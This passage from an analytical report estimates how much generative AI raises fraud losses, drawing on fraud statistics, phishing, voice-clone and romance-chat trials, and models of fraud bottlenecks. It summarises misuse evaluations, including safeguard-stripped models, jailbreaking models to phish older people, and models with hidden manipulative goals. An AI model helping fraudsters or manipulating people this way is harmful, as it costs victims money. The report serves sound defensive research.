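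Comparing fraud across languages should provide a sharper test. Most international scammers could already write English, so machine translation should help them more against Finns or Japanese than against Americans. Fraud in less widely spoken languages should then have grown faster than fraud in English after 2022. But the FBI and UK Finance classify fraud by type and payment method, not by language, and the countries compared above do much of their business in English. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) lists translation among the ways fraud networks used ChatGPT, so scammers do use AI to translate, but how much this increases fraud is unknown.

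### Other things that changed at the same time

Cryptocurrency is probably the most important confounder, meaning another cause that changed alongside AI and could produce the same trend. American losses in complaints that mention it came to $11.4 billion in 2025. *Singaporeans lost record US$822 million to scams in 2024* (Chua, South China Morning Post, 2025) reports that cryptocurrency's share of Singapore's scam losses rose from 6.8% in 2023 to 24.3% in 2024. That is a rise from about S$44 million to S$270 million, or roughly half of that year's increase in scam losses. But subtracting cryptocurrency fraud would be a mistake, because a chatbot may have written the messages that led a victim to a fake exchange, in which case both causes contributed to the same loss.

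Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia also expanded. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to groups that use trafficked people as forced labour. According to Frank on Fraud, the US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to operations in the region in 2024, 66% more than the year before. That implies an increase of about $4 billion, nearly equal to the whole rise in FBI-reported losses that year, though the two agencies may not have counted the same things. Without AI, these groups would have captive workers type their messages. Because that labour was already very cheap, AI may give them a smaller advantage than it would give a lone offender.

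When payments get easier, people make more of them, so fraud rises even if each payment is no riskier. UK Finance recorded 21% more cases of mobile banking fraud in 2025 and links the growth to wider use of banking apps. Open Banking (2026) monitors instant payments that British customers make from their bank accounts through other companies' apps and websites. It found fraud in about 1 in 4,200 of these payments in early 2026, which was a higher rate than a year before but a return to an earlier level.

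Criminals could also buy better tools that did not involve AI. Phishing kits are ready-made packages for building fake websites and sending messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that uses Reddit data, reports that these kits became easier to get over the same period. By 2025 the kits affected at least 121 countries. They help beginners launch campaigns cheaply, the same effect that many people attribute to language models.

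A change in how complaints are recorded can look like a rise in fraud. In FBI figures, phishing complaints from people over 60 rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. A change in recording almost certainly explains most of that rise, so it should not be used as evidence about AI. Over the same two years, phishing complaints from people of all ages fell from 298,878 to 191,561, which means the over-60s' share went from 1% to 25%. The 1% is the odd figure, since over-60s filed 20% of all complaints in 2025. Perhaps most phishing complaints in 2023 carried no age. The average loss per phishing complaint also rose from $63 to $1,127, which suggests that the FBI was putting different cases into the category.

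Official figures also change after publication. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported that British cases of authorised fraud fell 20% in 2024, but UK Finance's newer report shows them almost flat, at 231,474 against 232,427 the year before. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, which the police revised a year later to S$500.2 million. The 17.9% fall in Singapore's losses in early 2026 therefore compares a first estimate with a revised one. If the new figure grows by as much as the old one did, the fall will be about 10%.

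Part of Australia's 7.8% rise in 2025 comes from the corporate regulator, whose total rose 44.5% after it simplified its online reporting form and received many complaints about a single case. British banks record a loss from an investment or romance scam when they confirm the fraud, sometimes years after the victim first paid, so the figures lag behind the crimes. Refunds may also have encouraged more British victims to report fraud.

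### A study built around the release of ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, attempted a causal estimate with an interrupted time series. This method fits one line to the weekly counts before an event and another to those after it, and treats the gap between them as the effect. Their model is:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since release + error

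Y is the number of reports in a week, and "after" is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ is the weekly trend before that date, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

They applied it to two websites. On AbuseIPDB, where network administrators report internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse, weekly reports jumped by 1.12 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 625,000 to 1.61 million. The old trend had reached about 4.6 million a week by then, so the jump was roughly 24%. On Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams, weekly reports jumped by 722, about 76% above trend.

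Luu and Samuel call the later decline on AbuseIPDB trivial beside the initial jump, but β₃ is a slope, so the decline grows by 16,670 weekly reports each week. By the end of their data, 48 weeks after the jump, it reaches about 800,000 reports a week, which leaves an effect of about 320,000 a week, or 6% above the old trend. The estimate of the slope is imprecise (p = 0.079), so the effect may have faded more slowly or faster. An immediate jump followed by a fade is a strange pattern for a new tool, since criminals need time to learn to use one.

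A more basic problem with the Chainabuse result is that the site was new. *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (TRM Labs, 2022) gives its opening date as 18 May 2022, but the data begin in January 2021. The site started with hundreds of reports, according to RTTNews' *TRM Labs Partners Crypto Industry To Launch Scam Reporting Platform*, yet the fitted line implies almost 50,000 before the opening date, so someone must have added most of the early ones later. By October 2023 the site had received nearly 500,000 (TRM Labs, 2023). A new site that attracts users quickly will show a surge in reports whether or not there are more scams, and a model that allows only one break, in November 2022, will attribute much of that surge to ChatGPT.

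Luu and Samuel checked their results with a second statistical model and, for Chainabuse, adjusted for the price of Bitcoin. They still found a jump, of 700 reports a week, but the interval widened to between 58 and 1,342, and the continued rise afterwards was no longer statistically significant. They had no control series, such as a type of abuse that a chatbot couldn't help with, so their estimate would attribute to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that happened in late 2022. That could include the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which happened in the month ChatGPT was released. Luu and Samuel urge caution about causality. Both datasets count reports, so estimating the money lost would take a further step even if the estimates were sound.

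### A range for the United States in 2025

Since no design isolates the effect, the most honest estimate combines the AI-involved share with an explicit guess about uplift. Let *m* be the money that operations using AI take, divided by what the same people would have taken without it. Then:

counterfactual losses = AI-involved losses × (1 − 1/*m*)

If AI raises an operation's takings by half, *m* is 1.5 and a third of its takings are due to AI. The table combines three values of *m* with the three estimates of AI-involved losses based on the count of AI-related complaints. The values of *m* are guesses, which trials may be able to replace.

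| AI-involved losses | *m* = 1.1 | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $261 million (lower bound) | $24 million | $87 million | $131 million |
| $893 million (as tagged) | $81 million | $298 million | $447 million |
| $8.9 billion (upper bound) | $809 million | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion |

The full range is $24 million to $4.5 billion, or 0.1% to 21% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. It rests on several further assumptions:

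- It covers only losses that victims reported to the FBI.
- A single *m* applies to every kind of fraud, and it includes the takings of people who would not have become offenders without AI.
- No other offender would have taken the same victims' money. If some would have, every cell is too high.
- It ignores fraud that banks prevented with their own AI, so it measures the effect of offenders' use and not of AI as a whole.

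The top row is almost certainly too low, and the highest figure, $4.5 billion, is hard to reconcile with past growth. Without that amount, losses in 2025 would have been $16.4 billion, and growth since 2022 would have averaged 17% a year, compared with roughly 30% from 2015 to 2020. Such a slowdown is possible, since Australia's losses fell over the same period, but growth in American losses would have had to slow sharply just as chatbots arrived. A reasonable estimate is that AI added between a few hundred million dollars and $3 billion to reported American losses in 2025, or about 1% to 14% of the total.

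## Measuring in trials what AI adds to a fraudster's work

The estimate of AI's effect on American losses depends on a guess about *m*, the ratio of an operation's takings with AI to its takings without it. Researchers could in principle measure this ratio by recruiting people to play the fraudster, giving half of them AI and the other half only baseline tools such as web search, and comparing how much money each half obtained. None of the experiments described here does this. In most of them, researchers send some targets a message written by AI and others a message written by a person, then count how many fall for it.

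### What a good trial needs

A trial needs a control group to measure uplift. If 11 in 100 people fall for an AI-written email, the uplift could be 11 points or zero, depending on how many would have fallen for an ordinary one. The control group should get the best that real offenders could manage without AI, because comparing AI with crude spam will show a larger effect than comparing it with a practised fraudster's work.

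The targets should resemble real victims and behave as they would at home. People who know they are in a study of scams may be unusually suspicious, which makes AI look weaker than it is, but people playing a role with nothing to lose may be careless, which makes it look stronger.

A trial should measure an outcome as close as possible to lost money. In the family-distress call, the grandmother has to believe the voice, agree to help and send the $3,000, and then her bank has to let the payment through. A trial that tests only whether she recognises the voice leaves out the later steps. Researchers can't steal people's savings, so they all measure an earlier step or use a harmless substitute for the payment.

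### What models provide when asked

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a large test of how much language models help with fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al., 2026) covers romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. For each crime, the researchers wrote sequences of prompts from a lone offender with few technical skills, a lone offender with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group. Each sequence had twelve prompts, two for each of six stages from planning the fraud to reaching more victims. Police and policy experts checked that the prompts resembled real cases.

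The team tested 14 models on these sequences under various settings, which produced 20,088 evaluations. Another language model graded the responses on two six-point scales. Actionability measures whether the response contains material an offender could use, and information access measures whether it improves on a web search.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
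| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic search would find |
| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | Quicker than doing the research by hand |
| 4 | Material ready to use | Detailed guidance, including how to fix problems |
| 5 | A tool that works under supervision | Details that are hard to find elsewhere |
| 6 | A tool that works almost alone | Predictions of future developments |

Of the responses, 88.5% scored two or below on actionability and 5.6% scored four or more. The corresponding figures for information access were 67.5% and 7.5%. Requests that hid their purpose got more help than openly criminal ones. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give offenders relatively minimal uplift through information unless they work hard to get around the safeguards.

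That conclusion seems slightly too reassuring. The percentages imply that a quarter of the responses scored exactly three on information access, meaning they saved time compared with manual research. Saving time helps an offender even if every fact was already online.

The averages also cover all 14 models, whereas an offender can choose the most helpful one. Two were open-weight models with their safety training removed, and they gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of cases. Newer and larger models were not generally more helpful, and the institute infers that safety training matters more than capability. This is plausible for the models it tested, but the two without safety training were fairly small, so the test can't show how much help a much stronger model would give without it.

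The study falls well short of a good trial, since no human user tried to do anything with the answers and there was no control group with a search engine. Experts judged from their own knowledge what a search would have found, which Mai and colleagues list as a limitation. The AI Security Institute notes in its summary that the test left out voice, images and video, which may give different levels of uplift. The newest models tested date from 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. The type of offender barely affected the scores, but only the wording of the requests differed between types, so the result doesn't show whether a beginner gains more than a gang.

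The test also measures added know-how better than saved labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* includes interviews with 34 insiders about their use of AI since mid-2024, and all of them described using ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies based on the conversation so far. None of this requires hard-to-find information, so it would score low on a scale of novelty, but a worker who can keep up more conversations may still take in more money.

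### Phishing emails

The best-known experiment on AI-written phishing has a control group and measures what people did. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They assigned the participants at random to four groups of about 25:

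| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

People were 4.5 times as likely to click on the AI emails as on ordinary spam (54% versus 12%), but no more likely than on the experts' emails. Most of the increase therefore comes from writing an email that suits the reader, which the experts did equally well, and an offender who could already do that would gain nothing per email. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%, and AI may have been noticeably better or worse than the experts.

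AI's clear advantage was cost. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per target when they did the same work by hand for four people, while the automated version cost about four cents. The experts had avoided much of that work by sending one email about research opportunities to their whole group. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a single email would work as well on a larger and more varied population.

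*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a much larger field study, supports the same conclusion. It ran simulated phishing campaigns across roughly 9,000 employees of a university, and the AI-written emails were at least as effective as those by the organisation's communications professionals. The targets were reading their normal work email, and some entered data after clicking, which is a step closer to a loss. Professional writers are a strong baseline for comparison with most offenders, though not necessarily with a gang that has practised deception for years.

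In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) chose more realistic targets but had no control group. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California, who had agreed to take part in a study on emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked at least one link. With so few clicks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. One model's 91 emails produced eight clicks, while 73 emails from two other models produced none.

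The 11% that people often remember does not measure uplift, because nobody sent these volunteers a human-written email for comparison. Ordinary spam got 12% in the earlier experiment with students, but students and retirees may differ so much that the comparison is worthless, so the trial needed its own control group. The volunteers may also have been more cautious than usual, since they knew about the study and received several emails within a few days.

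*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) uses a weaker outcome measure. The researchers showed people AI-written messages with four increasing levels of workplace detail and asked what they would do. They counted choosing to open the link as "click intention", which they caution isn't observed clicking. Such a survey can help compare messages, but people are poor judges of what they would do on a busy morning.

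### A week of conversation

The seven-day experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closer to a romance scammer's work. Each of 22 participants texted with two partners, a human and a language model, and believed both were people. Both partners tried to build trust, following an agenda modelled on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

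Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% (ten people) installed its app, compared with 18% (four people) for the human. They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

The experiment is unusual in having a proper comparison and targets who didn't know what they were facing. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The researchers asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which removes the stage at which most real targets stop replying.

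Installing a free app costs nothing, and according to the paper, the 46% reflects trust and doesn't predict financial loss. In the scam compounds the insiders described, workers who build trust hand the victim to a senior specialist, who gets the victim's money. The experiment tests the work that 87% of a compound's staff do, but not the specialist's.

### Cloned voices

For the family-distress call, the relevant comparison is between a voice clone and a human impostor. Tang and Groh (2026) come close to measuring this in *VIPBench*. They played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings, using the voices of 100 public figures, and asked whether both recordings came from the same person.

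| Second recording | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| The same speaker, another real recording | 69% |
| An AI clone of the speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker of similar background, age and gender | 26% |

Listeners' acceptance rate for the clone was about three-quarters of the way from their rate for a stranger to their rate for the real person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports a higher acceptance rate, with listeners judging a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. Those listeners were also better at matching two real recordings. In both experiments, listeners accepted clones about five-sixths as often as they accepted the real voice.

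These results probably overstate what cloning adds to a call. The strangers in the recordings weren't trying to sound like anyone, whereas an accomplice can sob, keep the call short and blame a bad line. Most listeners also didn't know the speakers. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested only unfamiliar voices, and they suggest that close friends or partners may be harder to fool. But familiarity may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. A grandmother knows her grandson's voice better than students know a professor's, but fear may make her worse at judging it.

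Other studies test whether people can tell that a voice is synthetic. Most find accuracy between 60% and 80%. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 participants classify 16 clips of the opening lines of scam calls about banks, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI.

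Such results imply little uplift per call for these scams. A person who can't tell a synthetic caller from a human one is as exposed as someone called by a human, and human callers have always made money this way. An undetectable generic voice mainly saves the offender wages. Cloning a particular person's voice is different because it lets the offender exploit the victim's trust in that person.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a fully automated AI caller tried to get sensitive information from participants playing a company's secretary. In the first wave, 46 of 60 gave it away. The success rate dropped significantly in later waves, when the researchers gave clearer instructions about protecting information, so the result depended heavily on how they described the job. The information was also fake, so participants lost nothing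 by disclosing it.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) describes a test in which researchers confirmed that their agent had moved real money through a real bank's website, which is about as close to a loss as an experiment can get. But a researcher played the victim and believed everything the agent said. The test therefore shows that a machine can carry out the steps of such a scam, but it doesn't measure how many people would go along with it.

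### From a click to a loss

A count of clicks doesn't measure how many people lose money, because a person who clicks may close the page, enter a false password, or ring the bank. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study was an 85-year-old retired physician. He said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. A count of clicks would treat him the same as someone whose payment went through.

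Heiding and colleagues had no data on what happens after a click, so in their economic model they used the share of clicks that lead to a sale in ordinary online marketing, which has a median of 2.35% and a low of 0.6%. They also assumed that each success brings in $136. On these assumptions, AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They acknowledge that their figures are probably too high because they left out the time an offender needs to turn a click into money.

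The model also applies the same conversion rate to every email, which is doubtful. Suppose an offender sends 10,000 emails, and AI raises the click rate from 12% to 48%. The 1,200 people who would have clicked on the crude version are probably the least careful. The 3,600 extra people clicked only because the new email was good, and many of them may become suspicious when a page asks for their bank details. Suppose 2.35% of the first group lose money, but only 0.6% of the second.

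| | Crude email | AI email, all clickers alike | AI email, extra clickers more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,200 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Payments | 28 | 113 | 50 |
| Money lost | $3,800 | $15,300 | $6,800 |
| Ratio to crude email | 1 | 4 | 1.8 |

Clicks quadruple, but losses rise by less than 80%. The 0.6% is a guess and could be too high or too low. A limit on how many payments the offender can collect and move would shrink the gain further. If the offender could already write as well as Heiding's experts, the same number of emails would do about as well without AI as with it.

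Trials can also understate AI's effect because they fix the number of attempts. Every participant in the phishing experiment received one email. Outside a trial, an offender who pays four cents for an email that used to take half an hour can send many more. Losses could then rise even if each email works less well than before. The British figures for 2025 would fit that pattern, since attempts rose much faster than confirmed cases.

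Persuasion experiments show how researchers could measure AI's effect on financial decisions without defrauding anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question about finance, health or public policy with a model that had a hidden goal, while a control group read similarly one-sided cards. Everyone then made a choice about committing real money. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between topics and countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

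People may trust an adviser without changing what they do with their money. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed the amounts they gave. The advisers were honest and the participants knew whom they were talking to, so a determined fraudster might have more influence.

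A fraud trial that measures payments would have to be large, because payments are much rarer than clicks. Heiding and colleagues calculated that they needed only 100 to 125 people, since they expected a big effect on clicks. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in payments from 2% to 3% of calls would need about 3,800 people in each group. That is expensive but feasible, since Google DeepMind's studies had more participants than the two groups combined.

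## Finding the stage that limits a fraud

Most of the trials test one step of a fraud, such as getting someone to click a link or accept a cloned voice as real. How much the offender gains from improving that step depends on the rest of the operation. A gang that already has more willing victims than it can collect money from gains nothing from a better email. The stage that limits an operation's total output is its bottleneck, and improving the other stages adds little until the bottleneck improves.

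### What AI changes at each stage

Most frauds run through seven stages: planning, finding targets, building a false identity, winning trust, getting payment, cash-out, and avoiding detection. Cash-out means moving stolen money through accounts, cryptocurrency or couriers until the offender can spend it. Mai and colleagues used a similar list to test how much language models help fraudsters, but their list left out cash-out, so their finding of low uplift doesn't cover that stage.

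At the planning stage, AI can suggest a scheme and organise the work. The models in that test mostly returned generic advice, and large scam operations already train their staff from playbooks, so any help probably goes to beginners. At the targeting stage, AI can research many people and write to each one individually. The evidence for this is good, at least on cost, since Heiding and colleagues automated the work for a few cents per person.

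The FBI's examples of false identities include invented dating profiles, fake celebrity endorsements, and job applicants whose lips don't quite match their voices on video. Mai and colleagues found that models helped most with prompts about impersonating a chief executive and least with prompts about identity theft. AI's effect on trust has the strongest experimental support. In the week-long trial, participants trusted a language model more than a human partner.

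Getting payment is harder to study in a trial, and persuasion continues well after the first transfer. The FBI describes investment scammers who show victims false profits, offer them loans so they can invest more, and finally charge "taxes" when they try to withdraw. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being scammed. A model that prolongs such a relationship could raise the loss per victim, which a count of clicks would not measure.

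There is little sign that AI helps directly with cash-out. The FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about scams in which couriers collected cash or gold, with an average loss of $430,000. These scams still need a person to make the collection, even though a language model can persuade someone to hand over gold.

AI might help offenders avoid detection by varying messages from victim to victim, which could get them past filters that look for repeated text. It might also let them operate with fewer workers, leaving police fewer people to arrest. Call centres need staff and premises that police can raid, and in 2025 the FBI and Indian police made about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations against them. Complaint data can't show how much either effect matters.

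### Why most attacks do not pay

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the economics before language models existed. In Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the starting point is that an attack makes sense for a criminal only if

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain per attempt, counting failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. Many attacks that work technically fail this test. One example comes from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011): a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

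In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley separates attacks that scale, such as bulk spam, from those that need work on every target, which at the time included researched emails and long conversations. Doubling the number of targets barely raises the cost of an attack that scales. An attacker who works target by target reaches few people, so they must pick victims with far more money than average. AI matters most to the economics here, because it can turn some of the work on individual targets into work that scales.

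Finding the right people is a problem of its own. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would fall for a scam and the offender needs 1 attempt in 20 to succeed in order to break even. Herley shows that the offender then needs some visible clue that is 500 times more common among people who would fall for it than among everyone else:

required ratio = T ÷ d = (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

Here T is the success rate needed to break even and d is the density of viable victims. This standard is very demanding, since by Herley's figures even a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. If AI made each attempt ten times cheaper, 1 success in 200 would be enough and the required ratio would fall to 50. The cost of an attempt would have to fall about 35-fold before a clue as informative as a mammogram was enough.

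Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that the absurdity of the classic scam email helps its sender. Each reply leads to hours of correspondence, so the scammer loses money on people who answer but later grow suspicious. A ridiculous story puts those people off at the start. If a language model can handle the correspondence for almost nothing, the scammer no longer needs to put anyone off and can send a believable story to everyone. A shift towards plausible first messages would therefore be some evidence that AI had made the correspondence less expensive, though scammers might also make that change simply because models write better.

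The same work suggests that the gain from cheaper attempts could be surprisingly large. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number found by a factor of 1,000, because there are a tenth as many victims and the scammer can profitably reach only a hundredth of the previous share of them. Since that share depends only on T ÷ d, a tenfold fall in cost could, in the same extreme case, increase the number of victims reached a hundredfold. This could happen only if the fraud had been reaching under 1% of its possible victims and the offender could collect from all the new ones.

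### The shortage of money mules

Collecting the money is often the hard part of a fraud. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2016), Florêncio and Herley used figures from 2007 to 2010 to examine what happens after a thief steals a bank password. The thief usually sends the money to a mule, who keeps a commission and forwards the rest abroad. The mule often believes this is a real job processing payments.

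They argue that thieves need mules to turn transfers that a bank can reverse into ones that it can't. American rules oblige banks to refund customers for transfers they didn't authorise. If a password alone were enough to move money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could send their savings to a second account, claim to have been robbed, and collect a refund. Banks would go bankrupt, so they make sure that they can reverse transfers made with only a password.

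*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) works through a transfer of $9,000. The mule keeps $900 and sends $8,100 to the thief. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. This leaves the mule $8,100 in debt, so the thief has in effect stolen the money from the mule.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that mules were much scarcer than passwords:

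- Criminals offered stolen bank logins for sale at 5% of the account balance or less. A thief who could easily empty an account would not sell it for so little.
- One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. Most mules handled a single transfer, so using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules.
- The networking company Cisco estimated that stolen logins could outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1.
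- PayPal was the target of 40% of phishing sites in 2007, while the four largest American investment firms, with over $4 trillion between them, together drew under 1% of attacks. One of the four, Fidelity, had weaker login security than PayPal, but it was harder to get money out.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small reduction in password theft would not reduce fraud. By the same logic, a small increase would not raise it. The prices are weaker evidence than they look, since researchers saw only asking prices, not completed sales. Logins could also have been cheap because buyers expected sellers to cheat them. But the other evidence doesn't depend on prices, and the PayPal comparison is particularly hard to explain if stealing the password was the main difficulty.

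Sellers who used spam to advertise pills, fake watches and pirated software faced a similar shortage, in banks to handle their payments. Researchers bought goods from these sellers and traced the payments. The 76 purchases they could trace went through 13 banks, and three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods advertised. A seller could replace a blocked web address for under a dollar, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, describes how people trying to stop abusive sellers then began targeting payment networks.

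### What has changed since those studies

Stolen passwords are a poor model for much of today's fraud. In a family-distress call, the victim makes the payment herself, so the refund rule for unauthorised transfers doesn't apply in the same way. Florêncio and Herley limited their claims to password theft from American consumers.

Fraudsters can still struggle to keep money sent by bank transfer. When victims report quickly, an FBI team asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of that money. These cases make up only about 0.4% of complaints, and the team picks ones where speed might help, so the share frozen across all fraudulent bank transfers is surely much lower.

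Two linked cases suggest the old shortage of accounts. In March 2025 a pensioner in Missouri who was trying to buy a property wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. Its owner was the victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The bank recognised the account and the money was returned. A gang with plenty of accounts would have been unlikely to direct $6 million to one that a bank had already frozen, although this gang may just have been careless.

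Cryptocurrency has probably eased the limit on investment fraud. When a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake trading platform, no bank can reverse the payment, so the offender doesn't need a mule to make it final. These scams accounted for 83% of reported investment losses in 2025. The offender still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money that is safe to spend. Complaints record only what victims sent, so they can't show whether launderers kept up.

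The labour involved in fraud has changed too. In the scam compounds that insiders described, 87% of the staff build trust with victims before senior specialists take over. When a scam depends on that much conversation and victims pay in cryptocurrency, labour is a more plausible limit than the supply of money mules.

### Three models of a bottleneck

The following models use invented numbers, but each gives a value for *m*, the ratio of takings with AI to takings without it.

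**AI speeds up part of the work.** Suppose a romance scammer who works alone spends ten hours on each successful fraud, six writing messages and four on everything else. AI makes the writing ten times faster. Each fraud now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 hours, so the scammer completes about 2.2 times as many:

*m* = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2

Even if the writing took no time, the other four hours would remain, so *m* could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. This formula is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a computer.

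The model assumes that people can move to whatever work remains, as a lone scammer does automatically. In a compound where 87% of the labour goes on building trust, making that work ten times faster gives *m* = 1 ÷ (0.13 + 0.087) = 4.6, but only if the staff it frees can do the specialists' job. If they can't, and the specialists are already fully occupied, output doesn't rise.

**Cash-out capacity is fixed.** Suppose a gang making family-distress calls has three couriers who can each collect 20 payments of $3,000 a month. The most it can take is 60 × $3,000 = $180,000 a month. If 80 people a month already agree to pay, a cloned voice that raises the number to 120 adds nothing to the gang's takings, and *m* = 1. If only 40 agreed before, a cloned voice can raise takings from $120,000 to at most $180,000, however good it gets.

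This model slightly understates the gain for a gang with more victims than it can collect from, because the gang can choose the richest. If the 60 collections averaged $4,000 each, takings would rise by a third with no extra couriers. Florêncio and Herley expected password thieves to pick out the best accounts in the same way.

**AI raises success at several stages in a row.** Suppose an investment scammer contacts 10,000 people. Of these, 10% reply, 10% of those who reply come to trust the scammer, and 20% of those who trust the scammer pay, giving 20 payments. If AI raises each rate by half, to 15%, 15% and 30%, there are about 67 payments:

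*m* = 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

Together, three modest improvements more than triple the takings, which a trial of any single stage would not show. But the extra people AI brings in at the first stage are probably more cautious, as with phishing clicks, so the gains should shrink at each later stage. With gains of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1, *m* is 2.1. The model also assumes that the scammer has time for all the extra conversations and can move all the extra money.

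| Model | *m* | Share of takings due to AI | Fraud it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the work is faster | 2.2 | 54% | Romance fraud, especially by one person |
| Cash-out is fixed | 1 | 0% | Stolen bank passwords; distress calls that use couriers |
| Three stages succeed more often | 3.4 | 70% | Investment fraud paid in cryptocurrency |

Business email compromise falls between the last two. AI may help at the first two stages, by choosing the right employee and writing a convincing message, while the bank's checks keep the third unchanged. That would give *m* = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and frozen transfers would then reduce what the gang keeps.

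A scammer who is both faster and more convincing could in principle take 2.2 × 3.4, or about 7.3, times as much. The actual increase would be smaller, because more successful conversations also take up more of the scammer's time, and smaller still if the number of couriers is fixed. The upper limit of 7.3 is still well above 2, the highest value used earlier to estimate AI's effect on American losses. Investment fraud accounts for most of the money lost in complaints that mention AI, so a higher *m* there would matter more than a higher *m* for distress calls.

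### If AI agents carried out every stage

In the first model, the work that AI doesn't do sets the ceiling. If AI did 95% of the work ten times faster, *m* would be 6.9 and the ceiling would be 20. With no human work left, labour would not limit the operation, and an offender could run as many copies of the agent as they could afford.

The evidence that agents can do this is still partial. When a voice agent moved real money, a researcher was playing a willing victim. Mai and colleagues gave very few responses either of the top two scores, which required a working tool, but the models they tested are now out of date.

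Full automation would probably move the bottleneck to the supply of victims or to cash-out. Florêncio and Herley point out that theft has no barriers to entry. New thieves keep arriving until the average return is no better than elsewhere, and the attention they attract leads banks and software companies to strengthen their defences. Cheap agents would make this crowding worse. Ten gangs with identical agents might each reach ten times as many people, but they would often reach the same people, whose savings they can take only once. Total losses would rise by much less than any one gang's *m* suggests.

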